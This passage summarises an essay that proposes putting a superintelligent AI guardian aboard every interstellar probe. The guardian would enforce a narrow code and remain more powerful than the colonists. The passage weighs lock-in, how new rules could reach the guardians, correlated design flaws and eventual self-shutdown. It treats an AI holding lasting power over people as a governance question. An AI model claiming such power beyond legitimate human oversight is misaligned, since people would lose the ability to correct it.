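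In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Forethought proposes a deliberate form of global founding. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI guardian, which would stop any new probe from leaving the colony without a copy of itself. The guardian would remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony, but would enforce only a narrow code against seizing others' resources, causing suffering on an enormous scale or endangering other star systems. H would be zero on the questions the code covers, but the colonists could govern themselves on everything else, so H could be as high as they liked there.

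The case for putting a guardian aboard every probe is that punishment from afar would come too late. If one galaxy's inhabitants conquered another's, their neighbours might not find out for millions of years. The guardians could receive new rules from legitimate authorities, but the essay leaves open how anyone would choose those authorities. It acknowledges that the plan would itself be a form of lock-in, which its writers would probably oppose without strong guarantees that the guardians would keep to the code.

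Identical guardians would also share any flaw. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1 percent chance that all the guardians fail. With ten independent designs, the chance that all fail is practically zero, but the chance that at least one design fails is almost 10 percent. Ten designs are safer if a failure harms only the colonies that use the faulty design, but a single design is safer if one failed guardian could let a colony destroy all the others.

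The essay also suggests that the guardians could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. By then a disaster in one galaxy could not spread to another, and settlers or messages from one galaxy could not restore values that another had lost.
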